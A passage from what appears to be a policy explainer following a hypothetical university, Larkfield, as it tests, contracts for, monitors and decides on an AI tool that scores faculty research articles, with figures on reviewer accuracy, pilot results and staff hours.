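Some groups are too small for Larkfield to test on its own. If only four people there study Indigenous languages, no local sample can show whether the tool is fair to them. Larkfield can choose not to use the tool on their work, or it can ask other universities to help build a larger sample.

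### Testing the reviewers

If the tool replaced the second colleague, the remaining colleague would have to notice its errors. To test this, the committee asks 20 reviewers to rate ten articles each from closed cases. Four of the ten carry a deliberately wrong score, such as a 2 for an article that both experts had given a 4. In total, 80 scores are wrong and 120 are unaltered.

Half the reviewers see the tool's score first, as on the vendor's standard screen, and the others record their own rating before they see it. Reviewers correct 18 of 40 wrong scores (45%) when they see the score first and 34 of 40 (85%) when they rate first. They also change 12 of the 120 unaltered scores, so they aren't rejecting every score.

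The standard screen therefore fails the pass mark of 80%. The rating-first version passes, but its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 93% because the test included only 40 wrong scores. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 40 answers come from only ten people. The reviewers also knew they were being tested, and may have been more careful than they would be in the last week of term.

### The shadow pilot

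For one annual cycle, the tool scores every article while colleagues do their normal reading. Only an analyst outside the process sees the scores. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small and short, an agency's AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. Larkfield tells all its faculty about the pilot and lets them withdraw their work.

In the pilot, the tool loses part of the text in 48 of the 1,600 articles, or 3%. The local test had missed this fault because staff had checked its 200 files by hand. The vendor adds an automatic check that compares the number of pages in each file with the number the tool processed.

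The pilot also tests the tool's search. Once the awards are final, the panel reads 120 science and engineering articles that no chair had nominated. Half come from the top of the tool's list and half are chosen at random, and the panel doesn't know which are which. It judges 22 of the 60 listed articles outstanding, compared with 6 of the 60 random ones. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 41. It is unlikely to be due to chance, so the tool passes this test.

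Like the Estonian trial, the pilot can't show whether faculty would start writing for the tool.

### Contract terms

Larkfield negotiates the contract before it decides, because it can't use a tool safely if the vendor won't let anyone check it. The main terms are:

- **Audit access.** Larkfield and an outside auditor can test the tool at any time and read its instructions in confidence. Canada's directive reserves a similar right to test proprietary systems and to bring in outside auditors.
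- **Model changes.** The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model or instructions and keeps the old version running until Larkfield has finished its retest.
- **Data use.** Neither the vendor nor its suppliers may train models on Larkfield's files or scores. Vought recommends that agencies forbid such use unless they give express permission.
- **Exit.** Larkfield can leave without penalty if the tool fails a retest. The vendor returns the logs in a common format and then deletes its own copies.

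The contract also needs a deadline for the vendor to answer complaints. The US Defense Department gives vendors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about certain faulty LLM outputs, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A university's appeal period might end before then, so Larkfield asks for five business days.

A small vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to keep the model running if that company retires it. Larkfield could ask for a model it can download and store itself. If the vendor can't offer one, the contract should let Larkfield suspend its payments until the replacement passes.

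### Retesting after an update

Vought asks agencies to plan reassessments after significant modifications, including any update that makes earlier tests misleading. A university can't know whether an update has done that without rerunning some of those tests.

The retest takes little work because Larkfield has kept the 200 articles and their expert scores. Staff run the new version on the same articles, which takes about 20 hours, and nobody has to reread them. If the correlation stayed at 0.50 but the average score rose by 0.2 points, the change wouldn't affect the search, which uses only the order of the articles. It would increase many people's ratings, though, if the scores counted toward pay raises.

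The order can also change while the correlation stays the same. If only 35 of the tool's previous top 60 articles remain in its new top 60, the earlier pilot provides little evidence about the other 25, and the panel would need to read them before relying on the new version. Larkfield should also replace some of the 200 articles every year, because newer models may have been trained on them.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

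M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, but an agency's AI officer can waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations. Larkfield doesn't allow waivers, because it can run its awards without the tool. It writes these rules for the search:

| What happens | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model without notice or refuses an audit | Stops using the tool that day |
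| More than 2% of files in a monthly sample have missing text | Stops until the vendor fixes the fault, then reruns the affected files |
| Someone uses a score in a rating, raise or tenure case | Stops the tool and reopens the case |
| Over two years, the list contains fewer than twice as many outstanding articles as a random list | Ends the contract |

To apply the last rule, the panel reads 50 random articles every year, mixed in with those from the tool's list. If five of the 50 are outstanding, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. One bad year could be due to chance, so the rule covers two years. The other rules concern clear faults, so Larkfield has no reason to wait for more evidence.

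The third rule is probably the hardest to enforce. A chair who learns that a colleague's article was missing from the list may think less of the article, even if she never writes that down. Larkfield therefore gives the list only to the panel and deletes the scores after the award appeals period.

### Staff time

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Defining the uses and consulting faculty | 60 |
| Checking vendor evidence and data handling, negotiating the contract | 80 |
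| Local test, including 400 expert readings | 340 |
| Tests for bias between groups | 40 |
| Reviewer test, including 200 readings | 170 |
| Shadow pilot, including 120 readings | 130 |
| **Total** | **820** |

If the tool replaced the second colleague, it would save 1,200 hours a year. Monitoring and retests would take about 140 of those, so Larkfield would recover its 820 hours within the first year, not counting the license fee.

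A smaller institution would not save enough time to make up for the hours spent on testing. The number of articles a test needs depends on how precise the answer must be, and hardly at all on the size of the university. A college that reviews 200 articles a year would save 150 hours but spend 140 on monitoring, and the remaining 10 hours a year would realistically never make up for the testing. With a three-year contract, a university would need to review about 550 articles a year to save as much time as it spends on testing and monitoring. Colleges that review fewer could pool their articles and share one test, although each would still have to test its own reviewers.

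The tool saves less time on the search. At the pilot's rates, 100 articles from its list would include about 37 outstanding ones, and the panel would have to read about 370 random articles to find as many. The tool therefore saves about 270 readings, or 200 hours, but monitoring it takes about 80 of those hours. If Larkfield had wanted the tool only for the search, it could have skipped the reviewer test, but it would still have needed more than five years to recover the other 650 hours, and inviting self-nominations would have been better. Because Larkfield has already spent those hours, it now only has to decide whether the search is worth continuing.

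### The decision

A statistician who took no part in the tests reviews the results, as M-25-21 would require of a federal agency. Her comments go to the faculty committee and to the provost, who has to sign the decision.

Larkfield refuses to use the scores in annual ratings. The tool met the accuracy mark only in science and engineering, and reviewers using the vendor's standard screen missed more than half of the wrong scores. The vendor proposes to limit the tool to scientists and have reviewers rate the work before seeing its scores. That would address both problems but not the bias against survey and interview studies, which some scientists publish. Since the tool would supply half of each rating, a gap of 0.30 points would lower such a scientist's rating by 0.15 every year. The committee recommends that Larkfield ask for one publication instead of two, which would also save more time.

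Larkfield approves the search for one year, in science and engineering only. The tool found outstanding articles that chairs had overlooked, and the panel reads every article before it gives an award. If the tool misses a good article, the author is no worse off than under the old system, except that she may face more competition for a limited number of awards. To reduce the effect of the bias, the tool ranks survey and interview studies on a separate list. Faculty in every field can also nominate themselves, so nobody depends on the tool to be considered.
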